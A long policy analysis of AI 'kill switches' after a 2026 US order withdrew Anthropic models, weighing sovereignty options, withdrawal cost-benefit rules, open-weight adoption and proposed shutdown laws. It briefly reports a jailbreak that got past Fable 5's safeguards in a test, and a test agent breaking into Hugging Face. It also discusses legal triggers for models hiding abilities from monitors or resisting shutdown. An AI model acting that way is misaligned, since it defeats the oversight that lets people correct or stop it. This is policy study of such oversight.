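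In Britain the debate was largely about defence. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the country's security now depended on its AI capability, and that Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that British regulation had put safety ahead of building competitive AI. G7 leaders were due to have a working dinner with Amodei and other AI executives the following Wednesday, while talks about restoring the models continued.

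India was already trying to keep its options open before the order. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, delegates discussed a coalition of "middle powers" that would rely less on the United States and China. India also used the summit to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for chips and other advanced technology that includes Japan, South Korea and Britain.

The EU's main response was a package of measures that the Commission had already proposed on 3 June, nine days before the withdrawal. It included the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The package set a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology,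 called it "very feeble". By mid-July the Commission had yet to negotiate the act with the European Parliament and national governments, so the June order had led to many statements but little new capacity.

Foreigners had some protection under the order because American companies lost the models too and had just as much reason to want them back. That protection weakened when selected US organisations regained Mythos 5 while foreign customers were still waiting. If providers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could exclude foreigners without inconveniencing Americans, and the US government would be under less pressure to lift it.

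### Build domestic models

Building models at home had the broadest political support. Janas, in *Washington, Anthropic, and the AI kill switch*, found that Jordan Bardella of the French far right agreed with the Commission on this, which is rare. The best argument for it is that if the strongest models can find software flaws that others miss, a country without one depends on its allies to share what they find for its cybersecurity. Gitta Kutyniok, a researcher at LMU Munich, called for an "Airbus moment", after the European aircraft maker, with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing.

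Europe faces large obstacles in developing its own AI. *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe's Sovereignty Conundrum*, a Respublica article by Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova, says that American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and European ones only a handful. Europe has just under 5% of the world's large clusters of AI chips, compared with about 74% in the United States, and its companies pay roughly twice as much for electricity. Mistral, the leading European developer, is well behind on difficult reasoning.

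Allison and Rugova also identify a paradox in the Commission's proposal. The most sensitive public services would face the strictest rules on using European suppliers, which would make them less vulnerable to Washington but might leave them with the weakest models and the weakest defences against hackers.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, would rather build smaller models that need less electricity, and asks whether a performance gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of a race. It probably doesn't for writing a hospital's discharge letters, but it might for finding security flaws before an attacker does.

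A domestic model also has a kill switch, and a domestic company under the national government's jurisdiction controls it. Most countries would prefer that, but a hospital in Lyon that used only Mistral would still depend on a single provider. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues that Europe needs several providers of its own, which multiplies the cost.

### Secure access by contract or treaty

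Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable 5 and should negotiate for access to them. Governments would write guarantees of access into contracts, tie those guarantees to investment in data centres, and threaten trade measures if the United States broke them. This would let Europeans keep using the best models. It would cost far less than building such models and could start much sooner.

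A contract with Anthropic doesn't bind the US government. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving its customers in June, but it had to obey the order. A treaty would bind the government, but trade agreements usually include an exception for national security, which is the reason the government gave for the order. Threats of retaliation might help if Europe were willing to carry them out and accept the damage to its own economy.

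Putting the servers in Europe offers limited protection. The French Council thought that data centres on French soil could give Paris some leverage in negotiations, but would not prevent a cut-off of American services running inside them. An arrangement like the Pentagon's, with a copy of the model on systems the developer can't reach, would be a stronger guarantee. The copy would keep working through a dispute, although the supplier or its government could still withhold the next version. American officials might also refuse to let a dangerous model's weights leave their control, and the developer would have more copies to protect from theft.

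### Pool computing power

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain pool their computing capacity. Janas calls a similar idea an insurance policy. A pool could support a training project that no single member could afford, and Washington would find it harder to pressure ten governments than one.

According to Nolan, the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Even if every other country contributed all its capacity, the pool would be about a ninth the size of the two leaders' combined, and much of it is already in use. The members would also have to agree on whose projects came first in an emergency, when each would be tempted to keep its machines for itself. Britain and Japan also belong to Pax Silica, so they might hesitate to join anything that looked like a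 rival. Pooling therefore seems more promising for keeping existing models running than for catching up with the leaders.

### Use open-weight models

No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model that an organisation runs on its own machines, even if the model came from that government's country. Allison and Rugova argue that publicly funding open models, and systems that can swap one model for another, would cost far less than building a European competitor to Claude. The EU already supports OpenEuroLLM, a group that trains open models on European machines.

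However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Allison and Rugova doubt that European governments would accept them for sensitive work. Companies may also stop releasing open models. Hein warns that nobody should count on them to keep doing so for free, and the French Council sees growing distrust of open models in the United States.

A country that paid for a strong open-weight model would also give up any way to cut off criminals who downloaded it. That seems acceptable for a model that writes letters and summarises files. It is much harder to justify for one that can break into networks, the kind governments were most upset to lose access to in June.

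### Accept the dependence

There is a respectable case for doing nothing, though few politicians defend it. The June withdrawal probably did little damage to most customers, and countries already depend on foreigners for medicines, fuel and aircraft parts. Hundreds of billions of euros might be better spent on hospitals than on avoiding a rare, short interruption.

Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gives a good reason to doubt this. He rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because AI is becoming part of the ordinary economy, so a cut-off during a diplomatic conflict could stop everyday business as well as weaken defence. A cut-off will therefore do more damage as companies use the models for more of their work. A government that puts off finding alternatives saves money now, but it may later face higher prices and have a weaker bargaining position.

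### Does the United States lose by using the switch?

Dependence might be safer than it looks if using the switch also hurts the country that controls it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control could give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage its allies to rely on it less in the long term. Washington wants those allies to build on American chips and models before China can supply them. Each sudden cut-off makes that offer less attractive, including to countries that were never cut off for long.

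This argument is plausible, but the prospect of losing customers would restrain Washington only if its allies had an acceptable alternative. At present most would have to settle for a weaker model or a Chinese one, and an official worried about a cyberweapon might well tolerate some lost sales. The loss would also come slowly, as companies chose other suppliers for new projects, whereas the danger that prompted an order would seem immediate. Because customers who can switch suppliers are harder to threaten, Europe's spending on alternatives could be useful even if its models never catch up.

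## Does dependence make the switch harder to use?

The more organisations rely on a model, the more damage a withdrawal does, so anyone who weighs that damage will want stronger evidence of danger before ordering one. Growing dependence could therefore reduce the safety benefit of revocable access. This argument is strong for full withdrawals of widely used models but much weaker for narrower measures. There is little direct evidence that dependence has yet stopped anyone from using the switch.

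### A rule for withdrawing a model

Suppose officials suspect that criminals can use a model to attack power companies. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that withdrawing the model would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the disruption. On average, a withdrawal does more good than harm if:

**p · H > C**

In an illustrative example, *H* is $10 billion and *C* is $0.2 billion because the model is new and few customers rely on it. Officials should then withdraw the model whenever the chance of real danger is above 2%. If hospitals and banks later build it into their work and *C* rises to $4 billion, withdrawal is justified only when the chance is above 40%. A warning that justified a withdrawal in the model's first week might then justify only more tests.

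*H* includes only the harm a withdrawal would prevent, so late action and displacement both reduce it, as they do in the averted-harm formula.

Officials often have options between withdrawing the model and doing nothing. Suppose engineers could block the model's work on industrial control systems, which would remove 80% of the harm at 10% of the cost of withdrawal. With heavy dependence, the block would cost $0.4 billion and avert $8 billion in harm if the danger is real, so it is worth using when the probability of danger is above 5%.

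| Choice | Light dependence (*C* = $0.2 billion) | Heavy dependence (*C* = $4 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model rather than do nothing | Above 2% | Above 40% |
| Use the partial block rather than do nothing | Above 0.25% | Above 5% |
| Withdraw the model rather than use the partial block | Above 9% | Never |

Compared with the block, a withdrawal averts the remaining $2 billion of harm but costs another $3.6 billion, so it is never the better choice, even if the danger is certain. With these numbers, the 40% threshold matters only if the engineers have no good partial measure.

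Authorities may not have a narrower option than shutting off the whole model. If a jailbreak works on many kinds of task, there is no single ability to block, and narrow measures take preparation. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for financial firms, makes the point about preparation in the case of data centres. Stopping one dangerous system without stopping its neighbours requires a map of which services depend on which machines. Without the map, the authorities may have to leave the dangerous system running or disable unrelated services.

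Dependence also matters less as the danger grows. If the model could help someone cause $1 trillion of damage, a withdrawal costing $4 billion would be worth it if it had more than a 0.4% chance of preventing that damage. The claim that dependence makes the switch unusable is therefore most convincing for serious but limited dangers, such as a wave of ransomware.

The argument that dependence makes the switch harder to use is less convincing if the danger comes from a fault in the model itself. If a model starts putting wrong doses into discharge letters, each additional hospital that uses it increases the disruption a withdrawal would cause, but also the number of patients a withdrawal would protect.

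Dependence might lead officials to delay using the switch before it leads them to refuse. A credible phone call may be enough to act on if the threshold is 2%, but at 40% officials would want to test the jailbreak first, and criminals could use the model during the test.

### Who pays for a withdrawal?

The rule so far includes everyone's losses, but nobody who controls a switch bears all of them. A provider that withdraws a model loses revenue. O'Brien and colleagues add that some customers may leave for good, that the provider's reputation suffers when other companies' products break, and that customers may sue if their contracts didn't allow for a withdrawal. But the provider doesn't bear the cost of a hospital's overtime or a bank's delayed payments.

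A provider bears only a small part of the disruption from withdrawing a model, but it also escapes most of the harm from misuse, which falls on the criminals' victims. It may therefore withdraw a model too late as well as too readily. Suppose the provider would bear $0.3 billion of the $4 billion cost of disruption, and leaving a dangerous model up would cost it $0.5 billion in compensation and lost business. It would then withdraw the model only if the probability that the model was dangerous exceeded 60%, although the right threshold for society is 40%. If courts made it pay for half the harm, or $5 billion, its threshold would fall to 6%, and it would withdraw the model much too soon for its customers.

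O'Brien and colleagues expect providers to favor waiting over withdrawing a model. They predict that customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will press harder against corrections as more people use a model for more sensitive work. A cautious company may also lose business to a rival that keeps selling an equally risky model. The cautious company may doubt that a withdrawal is worth the trouble if open models will soon have the same abilities. As a result, companies may set the threshold for withdrawal too high or neglect to build the tools for it.

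These are arguments from 2023 about how companies would behave. The quick withdrawals of Tay and Galactica can't test them, because few people relied on either.

Some later events are consistent with the prediction but don't prove it. The return of GPT-4o shows that dependence can lead a company to restore a model it has removed, though OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o for being dangerous. The Pentagon gave itself months to stop using Claude, while civilian agencies with less at stake stopped immediately.

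The June 2026 order is also ambiguous evidence. The government left GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on sale, although both models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Many more customers had built products on those two models than on Fable 5. Dependence could explain the difference in treatment, but so could officials' stated view that the older models were no threat to national security.

Officials don't personally bear the losses from a disruption or an attack, but they may be blamed for either. If they ignore a warning and criminals black out a city, a committee will ask who received the warning. If they withdraw a harmless model, the losses are spread over thousands of firms, and nobody can prove that the attack would never have come. While dependence is light, this probably makes officials too quick to withdraw a model. Once hospitals rely on it, a mistaken withdrawal could also harm people whom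 the press can name, and an official might prefer to wait for someone else to decide. This argument is based on incentives, and one order in June is not enough to test it.

### Banks that were too big to fail

In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and panic spread through the financial system. The next day the government rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion. Economists call a firm "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that a government would rather save it. Lenders who expect a rescue charge the firm less interest. Its managers can also take bigger risks because taxpayers will cover some of the losses, a problem economists call moral hazard.

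In much the same way, a model could become too widely used to withdraw. If its provider knew that no government would dare to switch it off, the provider would have less reason to spend money on safeguards. It might even welcome customers who can't easily leave, since their dependence would protect it from regulators as well as competitors.

The comparison with banks is inexact. A government has to find money to rescue a bank but can leave a dangerous model running without spending anything, so it may be more tempted to do so. On the other hand, a bank that has lost its depositors' confidence can't usually close for three weeks and reopen, while an AI provider can survive losing a model. Anthropic lost its two best models for a time, kept selling the others and later went public.

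Failures also spread differently among AI providers than among banks. Banks owe one another money, so one bank's collapse can ruin others that were sound. When a model becomes unavailable, rival providers gain customers, and their main risk is that too many arrive at once.

However, replacing a model is harder than replacing a bank account. When a small American bank fails, regulators often close it on a Friday and have another bank serving its customers by Monday. This works because a dollar is worth the same in either bank. A hospital that moved its discharge letters to another company's model over a weekend would still have to check whether the new letters were safe.

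### When the switch is too easy to use

One advantage of dependence is that it gives people a reason to hesitate. A switch that costs its user almost nothing is easy to press on weak evidence, or for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose that $3.8 billion of the $4 billion cost falls on foreign customers. An official who counted only losses at home would act when the probability of harm exceeded 2%, although the right threshold is 40%.

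A provider can act on a false alarm without over-using the switch. If a withdrawal costs $0.2 billion and each of 20 warnings has a 5% chance of being right, acting on all of them costs $4 billion and averts about $10 billion of harm. That is a good policy even though about 19 of the 20 withdrawals will prove unnecessary. But customers may stop trusting the provider after so many needless withdrawals, and this loss of trust builds up and is easy to leave out of *C*.

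In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, complains that Washington had to improvise the June order with a trade rule, with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act under which the government would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. They want officials to have a partial block available before an emergency.

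According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the government could act after events such as unintended behaviour by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. This threshold guards against a shutdown based on rumour, but it is an imperfect guide to whether a shutdown is worthwhile, because *H* depends on the damage still to come. Even if past damage shows that the danger was real, future damage may be close to zero if engineers have fixed the fault.

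### Do cut-offs drive users to open-weight models?

Customers who fear a cut-off can move to an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. If enough of them do, each use of the switch will reduce the number of users it can protect or control. Moving has become fairly easy because the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate agrees with one from the research group Epoch AI.

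Sellers of open models saw the June withdrawal as an opportunity. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, declared that nobody should be able to withdraw the most advanced AI at a moment's notice. On the first Monday after the withdrawal, Zhipu's shares were up 34% in morning trading, according to Cailian Press's *大模型概念港股异动* (2026). But Zhipu had also just announced an open release of a new model, GLM-5.2. Shares in MiniMax, another Chinese maker of open models, were down 1%, so investors were probably reacting largely to the release.

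Yash Patel, chief executive of Applied Compute, said more companies had asked to avoid dependence on a single supplier in the past month than in the whole year before, according to *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026). Most of that month came before the withdrawal, since the article appeared five days after it.

Usage data are more informative than statements. Vercel and OpenRouter run gateways that give developers access to many companies' models, and the software company Databricks offers a similar service to large businesses. All three measure use in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates American companies' use of models.

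| Source | Open-weight share of tokens, earlier | Open-weight share of tokens, later |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 11% (April 2026) | 56% (August 2026) |
| OpenRouter | 31% (early December 2025) | 78% (late November 2026) |
| Databricks | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) |
| Menlo Ventures | 11% (September 2025) | 19% (September 2026) |

The August figure for Vercel comes from Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the Databricks figures come from Blake (2026), *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*. The other figures come from the companies' own reports.

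The shift is large, but much of it has other causes. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows that the open-weight share had already nearly tripled between April and June, mostly because of DeepSeek's cheap models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes the growth to open models becoming good enough for AI agents, which use so many tokens that small price differences matter. 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026) reports that Menlo Ventures put the average price of a million tokens at $0.13 for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones.

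Measured by spending instead of tokens, closed models still have a large lead, with nearly three-quarters of the money spent through OpenRouter. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts open models' share of spending at only 4%, and reports that Anthropic's share of what companies spend on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year that included the shutdown. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, but Vercel's data also show Anthropic's share of spending rising, from 61% in June to 65% in July. Customers who mainly feared losing access would be unlikely to give a larger share of their spending to the company that had just been forced to cut them off.

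The best direct evidence that customers leave when a model is withdrawn is a single figure in Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). When Fable 5 returned in July, its daily use went back almost exactly to the level before the withdrawal, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Vercel concludes that the work came back, but from different customers. That may be right, but the figure doesn't show how many of the early users stayed away. If ten times as many teams used the model in July as in its first few days, nine in ten would be new even if every early user had returned. The figure also doesn't show whether those who left switched to an open model.

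Companies trying open models mostly cite cost as the reason. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) interviewed a manager at the software firm SmartBear who hoped for lower bills and faster answers, and who worried that an AI lab might launch a competing product. The developer Andrew Marble decided to leave Claude nine days after the withdrawal, but in *There is minimal downside to switching to open models* (2026) he gave Claude's new identity checks as his main reason. Marble is one person, but his example points to a trade-off. A provider needs to know who its users are to cut off only the dangerous ones, and some honest users will leave rather than identify themselves.

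Gateway data would also omit the people most afraid of a cut-off, since they would run a model on their own machines. Many of the users in the data can still lose access. Vercel's open-weight shares cover only four Chinese labs that serve their own models, and any of those labs could refuse a customer, who would then have to find another host.

An honest user who moves to an open model doesn't directly help criminals, who could have downloaded it anyway. But the move does mean that a withdrawal would disrupt fewer customers. If such departures halved both *H* and *C*, the threshold would stay at 40%, but each justified withdrawal would do half as much good.

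The indirect effects could matter more. Customers' money helps open-weight developers train stronger models, and Vercel found that the open-weight share of spending more than doubled in July, to 8.6%. Customers also become a political force. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged the government not to ban Chinese models, and that by late July every major AI lab except Anthropic had signed a letter supporting open weights. As businesses rely more on open models, a ban would cost more, and a government would need stronger evidence of danger to impose one.

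## Who may order a shutdown, and under what rules?

The provider usually decides whether a warning justifies withdrawing a model. Its contracts let it cut customers off on broad grounds and owe them little afterwards. The US government and the European Commission can also force a model off the market, but under laws that were not written for emergencies. Members of Congress have proposed an emergency law, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

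### What the contract allows

In 2025, Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service let the company suspend a business customer if it reasonably believed that someone was attacking its services, that the customer was breaking its rules on use, or that serving the customer was illegal. It could also suspend customers if one of its suppliers cut it off. Anthropic promised reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem was over. It accepted no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension. It had to give 30 days' notice to end a contract without giving a reason.

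Suppose the hospital with the discharge-letter software buys Claude directly under these terms for $2,000 a month, and a mistaken suspension costs it $150,000 in overtime. Under the suspension clause, it would receive no compensation. For other kinds of failure, the terms capped most claims at the past 12 months' fees, here $24,000, and excluded lost profits and the cost of a substitute. Large customers can try to negotiate better terms, but a single hospital has little bargaining power.

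OpenAI's terms for individual users were similar. It could close an account if the user broke its rules, if the law required it, or if their use might harm OpenAI or anyone else. The user could appeal to OpenAI's support team, but taking the complaint outside the company meant a lawsuit or arbitration.

There is a reasonable case for such terms, since a provider that had to compensate every customer for a suspension might hesitate to stop an attack in progress. But the terms also remove much of the provider's financial reason to avoid mistakes or answer appeals quickly. Because a legal prohibition is a ground for suspension, customers who lost Fable 5 in June probably had little claim against Anthropic even if the government's order was unlawful.

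### Five sets of rules

The table compares two laws in force, two proposals and one bill that never became law, California's SB 1047. That bill would have let the developer decide when to shut down, but it is included because it would have required developers to consider the disruption a shutdown could cause.

| Law or bill | Who decides | Trigger | Milder steps first? | Notice to users | Appeal | Duty to weigh disruption |
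|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls (in force) | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy | Possible, not required | None | Inside the department, with little court review | A policy of considering the US economy |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | Possible, not required | None | EU courts, but the measure normally stands meanwhile | No specific duty |
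| AI Kill Switch Act (US, proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | The order must be proportionate | Yes, as far as practicable | To the secretary within 48 hours, or to a court, but the first does not pause the order | Only when writing the rules |
| "Last-resort" clause (UK, proposed) | Secretary of State | AI helps cause a network compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Not in the clause | None | High Court, for enforcement steps | None |
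| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | The developer | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Up to the developer | None | None | Yes, for critical infrastructure |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent under test had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsors also cite the June withdrawal in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

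The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a text dated ten days before its introduction, sets two thresholds. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through an API, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These tests could cover a cloud company that hosts someone else's model, or a software company that builds one into its products. A company that offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

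The bill's revenue test may leave out new models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the test as $500 million a year from "a model". If that is right, and each model has to qualify separately, Fable 5 could not have been covered when it came out in June 2026, because it had earned nothing in 2025. People also know least about the dangers of a model when it is newly released. The Department of Homeland Security could close this gap, since the bill requires it to revise the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

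The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. Any provider of a hosted model can presumably do most of this already, but under the bill a company that neglected this duty could be fined up to $2 million a day. Companies would also have to report an incident to the department within 15 days of learning of it.

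The secretary would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary could order any of the four steps, as long as the order is "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights and technical records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check that it had, inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

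If the order arrives at 5 pm on a Friday, the company has until 5 pm on Sunday to ask the secretary to reconsider. The model stays off while the company waits for a decision. If the company files at the last minute, the secretary has until the following Friday to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. A hospital that relies on the model can't use either route, because only the company that received the order may appeal.

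The bill also does not explain how an order ends. It sets no expiry date for orders and no test that a repaired model must pass. In June, Anthropic spent more than two weeks negotiating with officials who had not told it in their letter what to fix, and the same could happen under this bill.

A company that defies an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is about 15 times the daily revenue from the technology for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, but about 15% of daily revenue for one that earns $50 billion a year. A very large provider could therefore afford to keep a model running while it fought the order in court. The government could also ask a judge to enforce compliance, which would probably worry such a company more than the penalty.

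### The clauses on backups and critical infrastructure

The bill calls its graduated set of responses "deployment corrections", a term borrowed from O'Brien and colleagues (2023). Officials writing the rules must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup or an earlier version. The officials must also consider the risk that these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

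These clauses are better thought out than anything in the export rules that the government used in June, when most customers recovered by switching to an older Claude model. But they apply at the wrong moment, because officials have to consider backups and disruption only when they write general rules about what companies must be able to do. When the secretary orders a shutdown, the only test is whether the order is proportionate to the danger from the incident. The test doesn't cover the harm to hospitals that would lose service. A court might decide that a proportionate order has to take account of the damage it does, but legislators could write that requirement into the bill.

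The department only has to consider backups, so it could conclude that they are the customers' responsibility and still comply.

### Does it reach misuse, and can officials act before harm?

A "covered incident" is one of four things. The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down. The second is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The third is a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system. The fourth is a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing.

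Officials wouldn't always have to wait for harm, because a model that hides an ability from its monitors would meet the test. The bill is much weaker against a person who deliberately misuses a model that is working normally.

| Situation | Could the secretary order a shutdown? |
|---|---|
| A model on sale hides an ability from its monitors, but does no harm | Yes |
| A gang uses a jailbreak to write ransomware, which does $150 million of damage | Arguably, once the damage is done |
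| Police learn that a user is planning such an attack | Probably not |
| Researchers find a dangerous jailbreak and report it | No |
| An agent escapes from a company's own test and breaks into another firm | Unclear |

In the ransomware case, the department would argue that the developer never intended its model to help a gang. The company could reply that the gang caused the damage and the model only answered the gang's questions. The bill doesn't settle this. In the planned attack case, the company must have the means to suspend an account that it or the secretary has identified as a risk, but the bill gives the secretary no clear power to order a suspension until a covered incident has occurred.

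The fourth row describes what happened before the June order. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in a test, caused no damage and found no sign of a model acting on its own. Those events alone would not have brought Fable 5 under the new power. The last row resembles the July break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to others. The department could argue with some force that the test ended when the agent reached a real company's network, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Even so, the bill may not cover either of the two incidents its sponsors cite as reasons for it.

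Some supporters describe the power more broadly than the bill does. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the group's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie likewise refers to shutdowns "in the face of catastrophic risks". The bill mentions credible risk only where it describes what companies must be able to do, while an emergency order requires the secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred".

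Requiring an actual incident before a shutdown protects customers from one based on rumour, but it leaves the government without a power designed for acting before the harm is done, when revocable access is most valuable. A better rule might let officials order narrow measures, such as blocking one capability for a week, on credible evidence of a risk, and still require an actual incident for a full shutdown.

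### Powers already in use

The bill would not repeal or narrow export controls. If officials found its triggers too strict, they could go back to the trade law they used in June, which lets them act before anything has gone wrong. Congress exempted most decisions under that law from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. Its stated policy is to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, but that leaves out the economies of the foreign customers such an order is likely to affect. The bill's protections would therefore be stronger if it also stopped the Commerce Department from using an export order to withdraw a whole model from sale.

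The executive order of 2 June 2026 gives officials influence but no formal power to shut a model down. The early access it set up lets them test a model and raise objections before customers depend on it, when stopping it would in principle cause the least disruption. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have agreed to show the authorities new tools before release, but the commitment is voluntary.

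In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the top American fine.

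The Commission can act earlier than the American bill would allow, and against a wider range of dangers. It may demand that a provider reduce a "systemic risk" if the Commission's evaluation of the model raises serious and substantiated concern about one. The term includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or security, so it could cover a model that makes it easier for people to build weapons, even if the model always follows its instructions. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make any promises the provider offers legally binding.

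Evaluations and dialogues take time, so this procedure suits a danger that develops over months but would be slow against a jailbreak that criminals are already using. The article also does not require anyone to warn a model's users or give them time to move. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their duties under the act, so the Commission's position is strongest against newer models.

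### Britain's last-resort clause

British MPs tried to add a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let the government write regulations allowing a minister to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Conservatives and a member of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru.

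Three conditions would have to hold. The security or operation of an important network must have been compromised, an AI system must have caused or contributed to the compromise, and the compromise must pose a "catastrophic risk". That term means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

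Unlike the American bill, the clause plainly covers misuse, because it applies whether the AI system acted "through autonomous or non-autonomous means". A minister could also act before a catastrophe, but only after a network had been compromised, so the clause would not help against someone using a model to design a pathogen. It gives the minister no milder option than a shutdown and does not require them to consider who else uses the data centre. That omission is awkward because shutting down a data centre could cause large-scale disruption to essential services, one of the harms the clause is meant to prevent.

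The British clause is better than the American one on preparation and restarting. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

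If officials suspected that an operator was breaking these rules, they could close its premises or turn its systems off themselves. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation. The clause gives the operator's customers no such right, and anyone challenging the original shutdown order would presumably have to rely on ordinary judicial review of ministers' decisions.

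Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows the clause among those the House of Commons debated on 16 June, four days after Anthropic withdrew its models. Another proposal in that debate would have required a strategy to prevent "over-reliance on foreign providers". The shutdown power and this remedy for dependence were separate clauses, and neither would have required a minister to weigh one against the other.

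The shutdown clause evidently did not get into the bill before it reached the House of Lords, because Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version there. On 21 August, that amendment was awaiting debate, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Peers can't vote in Grand Committee, so a single objection keeps an amendment out, and its supporters would have to try again at a later stage.

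The Lords version replaces AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre" with systems "deployed on a substantial scale", and adds duties for the companies that deploy them. This would reach hosted models more directly than the Commons version, which put its duties on whoever runs the data centre, who may be unable to stop one model without stopping everything else. The Lords version also sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for failing to comply. It is unclear whether Britain could enforce that against an American company with its servers in Virginia.

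Kidron also proposed requiring the UK's AI Security Institute to assess and approve certain AI services before anyone could offer them in Britain. The provider would have to show that the service could not cross "red lines" such as evading shutdown or helping to develop biological weapons. Refusing a model before launch disrupts nobody's work. But since no provider can yet prove that its model resists every jailbreak, a strict reading of this rule might keep every strong model out of the country.

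### What SB 1047 got right

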